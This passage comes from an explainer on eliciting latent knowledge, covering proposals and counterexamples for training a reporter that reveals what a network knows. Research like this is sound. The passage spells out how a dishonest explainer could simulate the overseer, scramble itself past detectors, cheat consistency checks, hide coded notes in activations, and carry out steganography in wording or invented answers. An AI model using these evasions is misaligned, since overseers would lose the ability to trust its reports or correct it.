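The method works very well in the top row. In the bottom row, about four of 1,000 random selections would allow only translation, and about six would allow neither translation nor simulation. The four could still be useful, because Christiano and colleagues would in practice train many explainers with different penalties and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. But explainers given the other six would be guessing and could raise false alarms. The figures also overstate how well the method works, because footage is repetitive. If a simulator can use a neighbouring frame in place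 of a missing one, fewer than four selections in 1,000 will allow only translation.

Some entrants proposed hiding random parts of the input as well. The Alignment Research Center replies that a simulator could learn to guess the missing parts as best it can and answer accordingly. The simulator could also take into account that developers train only on questions that people felt sure about.

To explain a refused loan, a simulator usually needs less information than a faithful explainer. The simulator may need only the debt ratio and one or two other entries, whereas the faithful explainer may have to follow thousands of activations to see what the network did with those entries. If the network simply added up separate contributions, the faithful explainer would need only a few activations. Limiting the number of activations an explainer can see therefore helps most with networks that are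 already easy to interpret.

### Throwing away what the overseer saw

Prizewinners including Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed compressing the main model's state before the explainer sees it. A compressor network turns the activations into a shorter summary, which the explainer has to use to answer a large set of questions. Developers penalize the compressor either for the summary's length or for letting a reconstructor rebuild the footage from it. They hope the summary will contain enough information to locate the diamond but not enough to predict what someone watching the footage would think.

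Restricting the explainer to a summary can fail because the compressor that writes the summary still sees everything. The compressor can predict what a person would conclude from the footage, write down only those conclusions, and discard the footage. The explainer can then report those conclusions without simulating anyone. The summary is very short because it leaves out every distinction that people wouldn't draw. A safe diamond and a perfectly hidden theft look the same to the overseer, so the summary can treat them as one case. A translator would need the summary to distinguish them, but training on vetted cases never rewards that.

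The Alignment Research Center doubts that a real network could do this in full. The most obvious way would be to work out how likely a person would find each possible state of the world, which would take far too much computation. The Center says the proposal seems to make a bad explainer's job harder, but expects that the best practical compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others, and a developer wouldn't know which places were which.

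*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a working system with a similar bottleneck. An encoder, without access to the question, reduces the main model's activations to a few active concepts from a learned dictionary. A decoder then answers the question using only those concepts. The developers first train the pair to predict how web text continues, then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the main model's beliefs.

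The freezing matters for the counterexample. A compressor that learns from the overseer's answers can learn to store the overseer's opinions, but nobody's answers can change an encoder that is already frozen. The decoder can still go wrong. The system makes no attempt to hide what the overseer saw, and concepts that help to predict the next words of a text may say a good deal about the text itself. The decoder could reason from them as any reader would. (Requiring that someone can rebuild the activations from the explanation is a different idea, which rewards the explainer for keeping information.)

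A tight limit on what reaches the explainer could keep the reason for a loan decision and drop nearly everything else, but it can't ensure that the reason is the true one. Picking one of the four entries on the loan form takes two bits, and the whole form takes many more. The compressor can apply the loan officer's rule of thumb to the form before dropping it, and "debt ratio" fits in the same two bits whether it is the true reason or the officer's guess. The limit also rules out more detailed explanations. To tell an applicant that the decision depended on a payment they missed in March, the explainer needs that part of the form.

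### Penalizing an explainer that would suit any main model

A translator depends on the details of the main model it translates. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might check whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the model's 38th and 187th variables are equal. The same test would produce gibberish in a model that used those variables for something else. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it would work equally well with any main model that represents footage in the same way. Developers could therefore penalize explainers that work with too many main models.

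Here an explainer "works with" a main model if people find its answers plausible given the model's predictions. Nobody can count all such models, so Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode searches for the simplest main model that the explainer works with. Writing $C$ for complexity, $M$ for the real main model and $M'$ for that simplest alternative, the penalty is

$$R = C(\text{explainer}) + C(M) - C(M').$$

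The penalty favors a translator that fits only models much like the real one, because $M'$ is then nearly as complex as $M$ and the last two terms almost cancel. The human simulator fits some very simple models, so its penalty includes most of the complexity of $M$.

The counterexample is a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to one particular main model. If it is, it answers as a person would. Otherwise it outputs nonsense, so it works with only that model. To do the check, it has to store a description of the model, which is long if the model is complicated and short if it is simple. The table gives made-up figures for both cases.

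| Complexity of main model | Explainer | Complexity of explainer | Simplest main model it works with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Direct translator | 300 | 800 | 500 |
| 1,000 | Human simulator | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| 1,000 | Human simulator with check | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 50 | Direct translator | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| 50 | Human simulator | 100 | 20 | 130 |
| 50 | Human simulator with check | 150 | 50 | 150 |

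The penalty selects the translator when the main model is complicated, but when the main model is simple, both simulators beat the translator and the check is unnecessary. A main model with a complexity of 50 can save an explainer at most 50 units, which is too little to offset the translator's extra 200 units of length compared with a simulator.

A main model can be enormous but simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model of physics with a huge number of atoms that all follow the same few laws, though the dictionary for it may still be long. They aren't sure the example holds up, because a good predictor also has to describe the starting conditions, which include all its information about human psychology. They think the penalty has significant promise when the explainer is much simpler than the main model, which they take to be the usual case. They would try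 it in practice if it gave complexity the same weight as fitting few main models. If fitting few models counted for more, an explainer could improve its score by memorizing parts of the main model.

The search for an alternative model also needs strict standards. If people judge answers one at a time, the simplest main model that any explainer works with may be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens.

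The bank would run into the same difficulty. Suppose the explainer that reruns the loan network with each entry changed were attached to a network that refuses people because of the last digit of their postcode. It would report that reason, and the officer would find it absurd. This explainer therefore works only with networks whose reasons an officer would accept, while a human simulator can produce a plausible reason for any network. The penalty favours the faithful explainer here, since it has no long dictionary to count against it. But the advantage is probably small, because a network that refuses everyone whose debt ratio is over 40% is about as simple as a loan network can be, and the officer would accept its reasons. So $M'$ is very simple for both explainers, and the penalty mostly depends on which explainer is shorter.

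### Penalizing knowledge of people

The remaining proposals target the simulator's model of the overseer. The Alignment Research Center lists several. Developers could train another network to predict human behaviour from the explainer's activations, and penalize the explainer if that network succeeds. They could measure how much the explainer would have to change to predict people well. Or they could look for structural similarities between the explainer and a network that is known to predict people.

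One entrant, who received an honourable mention, called the goal "mind-blindness". Developers would train a separate human simulator, then train a detector to predict that simulator's activations from the explainer's. The explainer would have to answer questions correctly while keeping the detector's accuracy as low as possible. The entrant conceded that an explainer could pretend to be bad at predicting people, or have weights that show no obvious sign of a simulator, but hoped that running a simulation on real inputs without leaving any trace in its activations would be harder.

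Developers who use these penalties need to define "predicting people" carefully, because any explainer that gives the right answers on the bank's vetted cases has also predicted the officer perfectly. To avoid punishing correct answers, they have to test whether the explainer predicts something else, such as the officer's answers in cases where the officer is unsure, or how sure the officer feels.

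The Center's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Scrambling rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but its inner workings are useless for any other purpose. Cryptographers think it plausible that very strong versions exist, and the Center says much weaker ones would defeat these proposals. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if simulating a person is much easier than translating, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler and faster than the translator. Two entrants had proposed extending the many-models penalty to explainers that developers could easily convert to work with other main models, but scrambling defeats that too.

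This shows that such an explainer could exist, but not how likely gradient descent is to find one. The mind-blindness proposal makes that more likely than the other proposals would, because it trains the explainer directly against a detector. Any change that hides the simulation from that detector lowers the loss, whether or not it removes the simulation. The penalty might also miss the explainer that reasons about lending as an officer would but has no representation of officers. A detector could pick up the similarity between the explainer's reasoning and an officer's, but a network that predicts how sure officers feel might have nothing to base its prediction on.

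A more basic objection applies to explanations of reasons. An explainer has to use words as its readers do, which takes a good deal of knowledge about people. When Christiano and colleagues set out what it would take to show that a model knows something, they assume that the model understands everything relevant about how people use language. This matters less for the diamond, because the answer can be "Yes" or "No". An explainer of reasons may have to decide whether an officer would take "the area you live in" to mean the postcode, the local unemployment rate or the price of nearby houses, and whether "inexperienced" is a fair word for something the network represents about a user. An explainer that knew nothing about other minds would get this wrong. A penalty strong enough to remove the human simulator's knowledge of people could also remove the knowledge that the faithful explainer needs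 to choose its words.

The bank could limit the explainer's language by making it choose from a list with one item for each entry on the form. The explainer would then need very little information about officers. But if the network refused an applicant because of a combination of entries that nobody at the bank has a name for, the list would have no item for that combination, and the explainer would have to pick a single entry instead.

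## Can consistency checks expose an explainer that predicts the overseer?

A human simulator works out each answer separately, and nothing makes its answers consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers all come from the same main model, so they should be as consistent as that model's picture of the world. An overseer who can't tell whether any single answer is true might therefore learn something by comparing many of them.

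Suppose two robbers put almost identical fake screens in front of the SmartVault's camera, but the screen's edge is visible in only one scene. The human simulator reports tampering in that scene and none in the other. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could alert an overseer who compared the scenes, because it would be strange if tampering happened only where people could spot it. The bank could compare loan applications in the same way. Suppose its network refuses one applicant and approves another who differs only in postcode. A human simulator that sees only the refusal may give the debt ratio as the reason, but an overseer who sees both applications knows that the approved applicant had the same ratio.

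### Answers that don't add up

Some inconsistencies show up only in statistics over many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with its own camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of its plans include an innocent-looking step, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The main model has learned that tampering follows in 49% of these plans. The overseer can see the step but doesn't understand its significance, and expects tampering in only 1% of them.

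When a plan includes the step, the main model therefore predicts a safe-looking diamond about 50% of the time, while the overseer would have expected 2%. The table shows what each explainer reports across all such plans.

| Reported share of plans with the step | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault tampers with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
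| Both | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The diamond looks safe in half the cases, and the human simulator has to explain why. A person would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about half of those cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Its answers therefore make tampering and safety seem mutually exclusive, although the main model doesn't represent them that way. An overseer can check for this without knowing the truth in any single case. They run the explainer on many inputs, find the conditions under which the diamond looks safe more often than they expected, and penalize answers that make tampering and safety mutually exclusive under those conditions.

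Consistency checks could make simulating the overseer take much more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about proofs. A single prover can work out what would most convince a checker. Two provers who can't communicate need answers that are consistent for every possible pair of questions, and in general they can't find such answers even in exponential time. An explainer that answers questions about one scene, without knowing which other scenes the overseer will pick, is in a similar position to the two provers. Telling the truth might then take the least computation, which would make the penalty on computing time more effective.

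However, the explainer only has to look consistent on the checks that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it could cheat on the check in the table. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for conditions under which two events would be rivals, and shift its answers the other way without contradicting the footage. It would do this for enough conditions to lower its penalty.

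The explainer must identify where people's expectations are wrong to shift in the right direction. Using the main model to find these errors could require running it on many inputs, which might take longer than translating. But a model somewhat better than a person's would reveal many of the same errors. If the person's model has size $N$, one of size $2N$ could be enough, and running it many times would still take almost no time compared with running a main model of size $10^{12}N$. The cheat might even get a lower penalty than the translator, because it can push the correlation past zero. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this would be fatal to the approach.

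Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth by themselves. People often have to choose between several consistent stories, and do so partly by preferring simple ones. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* similarly argues from logic that explainers will by default find interpretations of the main model's network that make the teacher's answers come out "true". It is much less clear whether cheating is also easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might give translation a large advantage. Their recipe for cheating is only a sketch for one family of checks, so it shows that a dishonest explainer could pass those checks, but not that training would produce one.

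Consistency might also help with the translator's long dictionary. The explainer could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, rather than exactly which arrangements of quarks count as a diamond. It could then search the main model for something that fits those facts. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, whereas a human simulator needs everything people believe about them. But a search for consistent answers may also turn up the human simulator, and nobody knows whether a short set of conditions could rule it out.

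Comparing several explainers helps less. Developers could train ten from different starting points and keep those that agree with the rest, but human simulators that predict the same overseer will agree with each other. The Alignment Research Center points out that this method can help only if some of the explainers are already translators, and that even then it may favour the simulators.

A more ambitious check would examine why the answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A translator's answers might show this pattern because the main model strongly connects its representations of those two facts. A human simulator's answers show it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find coherent. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about this approach in 2021, though they admitted they couldn't say exactly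 what a "reason" for consistency is.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the ELK report develops the idea with a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, as it would if nobody had touched the diamond, but this time because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Similarly, a language model might write a character who gives the same answer to two differently worded versions of a question. The model may have recognized the repeated question, or the answers may match by coincidence. Comparing only the answers can't distinguish these cases.

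### Small changes in the world

Suppose a robber makes a series of attempts, raising the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so a direct translator gives similar answers about both. A human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases and safe in the tenth.

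Sam Marks won one of the prizes in the ELK contest for proposing to penalize such jumps. The simplest version penalizes the explainer if its answers in two cases are far apart when the main model's activations are close together. Developers would ask about quantities that people expect to change smoothly, such as an object's position.

This assumes that similar activations represent similar situations, but a main model might instead describe the world in sentences of an internal language, in which "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word. A translator's answers would then have to jump whenever that word appeared, while a human simulator's might change less. Developers could train the main model to use a smoother representation, but the Alignment Research Center doubts that one always exists. The world itself also contains jumps. If a tiny increase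 in momentum lets a ball clear a wall instead of bouncing back, the ball can be somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

The main reason for a decision can also change abruptly. If the debt ratio and the postcode contribute almost equally to a refusal, a tiny change in either can switch which one contributes more. A faithful explainer that names the larger contribution must then change its answer, while a human simulator may keep naming the debt ratio. The bank could avoid this abrupt change by asking how much each entry contributed instead of which contributed most. Those amounts would change smoothly if the network adds up contributions, but might not otherwise.

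Developers can also build up the main model in small steps. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposals to train a series of gradually more powerful main models, each with its own explainer. Developers would penalize each explainer for how much it differs from the previous one, rather than for its total complexity. The first main model might be simple enough that translation is the easiest way to answer questions. After that, updating the translator slightly should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

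This could fail if the main model starts to use a fundamentally different way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, for example, a model can predict the grid cell by cell or by tracking moving objects such as gliders, and there may be no halfway point between the two methods. The main model can still switch gradually by averaging both predictions, with a small weight on the new one at first. But the explainer can't switch gradually in the same way, because it can't add a small fraction of a dictionary for the new method.

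Suppose, with made-up figures, that a routine update to the translator adds 1,000 units of length, while building a human simulator adds a million. Training therefore keeps updating the translator. Then the main model starts using a new prediction method, with a weight of 1%, and translating it requires a new dictionary of 10 million units. The dictionary is just as long however small the weight, so a human simulator incurs a smaller penalty for that part. The explainer now translates what the main model still represents in the old way and simulates a person for the rest. As later main models rely more on the new method, more of the answers will come from the simulator.

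The main model might already contain a translation between the two methods, which the explainer could reuse. For instance, it might use gliders for most of the grid and convert them into cells in regions that need more detail. The Center replies that if translation is very complex, the main model may improve its predictions more by refining the new method than by learning to convert between the two.

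### Rewarding answers that vary

If the footage is identical in two cases but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator gives the same answer both times, while a direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward explainers whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the main model's internal state changes.

A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the footage would think a robber equally likely to be hiding in any of three rooms. The simulator can pick a room using the last digit of some activation. Its answers then vary with the internal state and never contradict the footage, but they have nothing to do with where the robber is. An explainer for the loan network could do the same whenever an officer would accept either the debt ratio or the missed payment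 as a reason. The Center notes that if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, then simulating a person with this trick is also much simpler and faster.

One team of entrants disputed that the trick defeats their version, which received an honourable mention. They measure how the explainer's answer depends on the probabilities that the main model assigns to different situations. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer, which gives the direction in which to change those probabilities to alter the answer most. Some directions also alter the predicted footage. Let $Pg$ be what remains of $g$ after removing everything that lies in those directions. The penalty is

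$$R = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert Pg \rVert}.$$

If there are only two directions and the first alters the footage, an answer with $g = (3, 4)$ has a penalty of $5/4 = 1.25$. An answer with $g = (5, 0.1)$ depends almost entirely on the footage and has a penalty of about 50. For a pure human simulator, removing the first component leaves nothing, so the penalty is infinite.

The entrants argue that random choices don't help here, because a simulator bases them on one sampled situation, while the penalty depends on the full set of probabilities. A simulator could instead distort its answers according to those probabilities, but it would then score worse for departing from the answers people gave in training.

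This reply is weaker than it looks because $R$ is a ratio, so an answer with $g = (0.0003, 0.0004)$ gets the same penalty as one with $g = (3, 4)$. On an easy training question, a simulator may assign such a high probability to "Yes" that small changes in the footage barely affect its answer. A tiny, meaningless dependence on something off camera would then give it a good ratio and barely reduce its accuracy. The entrants also concede that the main model might contain machinery for predicting what a person would think of any footage. An explainer could use this machinery while depending very little on the footage, as the penalty measures dependence.

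### Changing the internal state

So far the overseer only compares cases that come up. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) proposes changing the main model's state on purpose. The check, for which he won a prize, goes roughly as follows:

1. The explainer answers a question about a case, for example that the diamond is in the room.
2. The overseer picks a different answer, such as "No".
3. A search finds the smallest change to the main model's internal state that makes the explainer give that answer.
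4. The main model recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
5. The explainer answers other questions about the new state, and nobody tells it what has changed.
6. The overseer judges whether those answers make sense together.

This gives the overseer knowledge that the footage doesn't contain. If the change removes the diamond but leaves the footage as it was, a simulator that looks only at the footage will describe a room with the diamond in it, and the overseer will know the description is wrong. A person who stages a theft also knows more than the footage shows, but can only stage thefts that people know how to carry out. Demski's check might cover situations that no person could set up.

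A consistency check that changes one fact inside the main model works best if the explainer reads each fact from a fixed place in that model. There may be no such place, which is also a problem for the proposals to limit which activations an explainer reads. If the fact that the diamond is in the room affects hundreds of scattered activations, it is hard to change that fact without changing anything else.

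A simulator can also treat the intervention as a coded instruction. It reserves a few activations for this purpose, and when they look normal, it answers as a person who had seen the footage would. Otherwise, it reads them as an instruction such as "answer as if somebody has taken the diamond", and simulates a person who has seen the footage but also believes somebody has taken the diamond. Suppose removing the diamond from the main model's representation of the world requires changing 500 activations, while writing the instruction requires changing only five. The search for the smallest change will then choose the instruction, and the simulator's later answers will all be consistent with each other.

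Demski described this failure himself. He observed that such an explainer would look suspicious because it always reads its note from the same place, and asked whether detecting this pattern could repair the proposal. A simulator could avoid the pattern by spreading the note across different places. Developers could add random noise to erase the note, but the noise may also disturb the real changes that a translator needs to read. They could also have one explainer make the change and another answer the questions, but explainers with similar training might learn the same code for passing notes. These measures make passing a note harder but not impossible.

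### If the debt ratio changed, would the decision?

The noticeboard trick works because the explainer's own answer determines what counts as a successful change. The bank can avoid this when it checks a reason on the application form. If the explainer attributes a refusal to the debt ratio, the bank can rerun the network with a lower ratio, as it did to vet its training cases. The explainer can't influence the network's new decision.

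Among the 1,000 refused loans from earlier, the human simulator gives the debt ratio as the reason 980 times. In 900 of those cases, lowering the debt ratio turns the refusal into an approval. In the other 80 the refusal stands, so the check catches exactly the false reasons that the officers accepted. But the bank has to test enough explanations to find a failure. If it picked 10 of the 980 at random, it would have about a 43% chance of seeing none, compared with about 1% if it picked 50.

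Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent run experiments of this kind on language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given code that picks a random number, and it gave the range of possible results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When it replaced them with "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30.

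That is good evidence about the model's behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that such explanations describe the internal computation. They also think many of the agent's explanations are partly wrong or miss important causes, even though they are often compelling and backed by experiments. In the loan network, for example, an explanation could pass the check and still leave out something important. Suppose the network scores the debt ratio and the postcode, adds the two scores, and refuses the loan if the total is over 10. The bank tests each entry by changing it so that it scores zero.

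| Applicant | Points for debt ratio | Points for postcode | Decision without the debt points | Decision without the postcode points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | Approve | Refuse |
| B | 6 | 6 | Approve | Approve |
| C | 12 | 12 | Refuse | Refuse |
| D | 3 | 12 | Refuse | Approve |

The check gives the right result on "debt ratio" for applicants A and D. C's explanation fails the check, although the debts alone would have been enough for a refusal. So a failure shows that changing the debt ratio alone wouldn't have helped the applicant, but not that the network ignored the ratio.

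B is the more worrying case. The explanation "debt ratio" passes the check, but so would "postcode". A human simulator can therefore pass by giving the part of the truth that a loan officer expects and omitting the part the officer would have missed. To catch this, the bank also has to change the entries that the explanation leaves out, which is easy with a four-entry form but much harder with a long prompt to a language model.

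The bank also has to be careful how it changes the debt ratio. If it lowers the ratio by raising the applicant's salary, the network may approve the loan because of the higher salary. Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that change several things at once. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording, because almost any edit might seem to explain a change like that.

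An explanation can be complete and correct even if the explainer read nothing from the network, because a loan officer who had seen only the form might have given the same one. The bank could compare predictions made with and without an explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did and as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also does. It would count how often an explanation corrects a loan officer's guess about what a lower debt ratio would do. Developers could also use the measured results to train the explainer.

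Some reasons don't appear in the input, as with the language model that gives cautious advice because it has represented the user as inexperienced. Researchers could rewrite the prompt to make the user sound like an expert, but this would change much else in the prompt. They could instead alter the activations that represent inexperience, but they would have to find them first. If they rely on the explainer to locate those activations, a human simulator could again direct the researchers to its noticeboard.

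## Does it help to require that another model can use the explanation?

Many entrants in the 2022 ELK contest proposed training a second network to do some task with the help of the explainer's answers, and rewarding the explainer when the answers helped. More prizewinners proposed a version of this than any other idea. According to the Alignment Research Center, the most common task was to guess the main model's activations. In other versions, the second network predicts later footage, or tries to tamper with the cameras or defend them.

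If a theft is hidden and the model is asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator's "No" lets the second network predict activations that go with a missing diamond, while a human simulator's "Yes" leads it to predict the same activations as for a safe diamond. The reward also seems to discourage picking an answer by the last digit of some activation, because a second network with limited computing time would have difficulty extracting the little information such an answer carries about the activations.

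It isn't enough for a person to be able to use the explanation. The Center considered rewarding an explainer for answers that help people predict later footage, and found that a human simulator would do very well. Someone who believes the diamond is safe will predict that the camera will keep showing it, and will be right because of the robber's screen, while someone who is told about the theft has to work out what the screen will show.

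### Hiding information in an answer

The two networks need not use words in their ordinary senses. If an explainer's paragraph has ten places where either of two phrasings would do, such as "refused" or "declined", the explainer can send any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ messages without changing the paragraph's meaning. It could give the human simulator's answer and use the phrasing to pass on facts about the activations. This is steganography, and the Center believes that explainers essentially always have such channels. Proposals with no defence against steganography received only an honourable mention.

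An explainer can also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 20 such questions, the true answer to each is "no" nine times in ten, and the answers are independent. Together, the true answers carry about 9.4 bits of information, while answers chosen to suit a code can carry 20 bits. An explainer rewarded for how much information it conveys therefore does better by making up the answers.

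The prizewinners had defences against both channels. Some removed variations in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with each other, which makes inventing them much harder. The Center replied that an explainer could still encode a message by choosing one complete story from the many that a person would consider possible. It could use its answer about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, for example, which has no bearing on the overseer's other questions. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but when somebody may have tampered with the cameras, the footage also leaves many relevant questions open, including whether any tampering took place. The explainer may then use its answer to that question as part of the code.

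An explainer might have no practical way to do this, because it would have to find consistent stories that also encode the right message. The Center called this an additional pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample defeated. The bank's case looks easier for the explainer. Suppose an officer would accept either "debt ratio" or "missed payment" for each of 100 refusals. Even an explainer that must pick its reasons from a fixed list can then send 100 bits through its choices without contradicting itself.

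### Making the main model rely on the answers

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for building the requirement into the main model itself. They split the model into two parts. The first part, the explainer, receives the observations and answers questions about them. The second part has to predict the rest of the footage using only the explainer's answers to its questions. If the explainer answers as a person would, its answers leave out anything it has worked out beyond a person's understanding, and the predictions get worse.

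The footage supplies the correct prediction even in situations no person could label. Training can therefore include cases missing from the bank's vetted data, provided that predicting them well takes more than human understanding. The second part learns by reinforcement because choosing questions is a series of actions. The explainer also trains on questions people have answered, which should keep its answers close to ordinary language.

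The team listed two ways this could fail. The parts could develop a code, or the second part could ask "What was the input?" and do all the computation itself. In the second case, the explainer can still answer questions about the diamond as a human simulator. The team suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers, and training another network to recognize questions and answers that don't look human. A penalty on unpredictability would help in the example with 20 questions, where the made-up answers carry about twice as much information as the true ones, but the team accepted that it wouldn't stop steganography in general. Forcing all predictions through a conversation may also make them less accurate, though perhaps not by much if a few high-level facts are enough.

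Other entrants wanted the main model to hand part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. A human simulator's description would be useless to this assistant, whereas a translation might let it save the main model some computation. But the main model could also get work out of the assistant dishonestly. In the Center's example, the main model describes a fictional computer in the corner of the room running a calculation the main model needs, and the assistant does the calculation to predict what happens next. Evan Hubinger suggested a subtler possibility, in which the main model shows the assistant what imaginary extra cameras would see. Those pictures are accurate and helpful until a robber does something that would fool the extra cameras too.

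### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a working system much like the most common prizewinning proposal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in English, and a third to rebuild the activations from the description. They don't present this as an answer to the ELK contest, but they describe one result as "eliciting the latent knowledge" of a model. They also acknowledge that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) explicitly connects the method to ELK, observing that anyone who labels a description as true or false of an activation has either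 solved the ELK problem or assumed it away.

The *verbalizer*, the model that writes the descriptions, starts as a copy of the main model. The researchers record the main model's activations at one position in a text and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. They insert these activations into the verbalizer's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the main model cut off after the same layer, reads those passages but not the original text and estimates the activations.

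Write $h$ for the activations, $z$ for the description and $\hat h(z)$ for the reconstructor's estimate. Training reduces the average squared error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes a description more likely when it leads to a smaller error.

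A plain copy of the main model writes nonsense when given raw activations in its prompt, so the verbalizer and reconstructor first go through a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarizes the features a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

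The main training also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which is based on a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word with those it had after the warm start. Moving away from the warm-start probabilities raises the loss, so the verbalizer keeps writing readable English.

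Claude writes its summaries from the text, without seeing any activations. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating a good reader's guess about what the main model is thinking, which is close to what a human simulator does when its overseer is an AI. Whether the verbalizer learns to report anything else depends on what the reconstruction loss rewards.

### What the reconstruction loss rewards

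Suppose the bank trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor on its loan network. The activations have a total variance of 25 units (the figures are made up), and a short summary of the application form determines 24 of them. The remaining unit comes from whether the debt ratio or the postcode decided the case. Each decides half the cases, and the summary doesn't contain enough detail to tell which one did.

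| Description | FVE |
|---|---|
| Summary of the form | 0.96 |
| Summary, with the reason an officer would guess from it | 0.96 |
| Summary, with the true reason | 1.00 |
| Summary, with the two reasons always swapped | 1.00 |
| Full copy of the form, with no reason | 1.00 |
| The true reason alone | 0.04 |

The officer's guess adds nothing, because the reconstructor could have derived it from the summary. This improves on training with the officers' grades, where the guess got the best score, because the reconstruction loss doesn't reward explanations for being convincing.

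But the loss doesn't require the true reason either. If the verbalizer always swaps the two reasons, the reconstructor learns to swap them back. A full copy of the form also does as well as the true reason, since the reconstructor starts as a copy of the network's own early layers and can repeat the calculation. When space is short, the true reason reduces the loss much less than the summary does. In this example, only the warm start and the KL penalty favour using "postcode" to mean the postcode.

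Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize that the verbalizer sometimes copies whole sentences from the text. It can't reproduce everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the texts used in training are longer. But even a short quotation can account for much of the reconstructor's accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a verbalizer on activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 with this verbalizer's descriptions.

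### Looking for codes

To look for steganography, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the wording of descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. It fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell much more when they rewrote the descriptions to be coherent or cut them to a few sentences, but those changes also remove information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, though they think enough further training would probably produce it. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions from a released autoencoder for an open model. This did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation.

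These tests are good at finding a code in the wording, the Center's first counterexample, but poorly suited to the second. If a verbalizer mentions one king when an activation is high and another when it is low, and the input text mentions neither, translating the explanation into French preserves the code.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this sort in small artificial settings. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling slots in a template, so he knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. Reconstruction depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims in the slots that carried codes. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output, the figure fell to between 8% and 23%. Reconstruction still depended on true claims,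 so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse, and the false claims must have carried information only between the two models that trained together.

Template stories are very different from Claude's training data, and nobody has shown such codes in a large autoencoder. But the experiment does show that the ordinary objective alone can produce them, at least in networks this small.

### False claims

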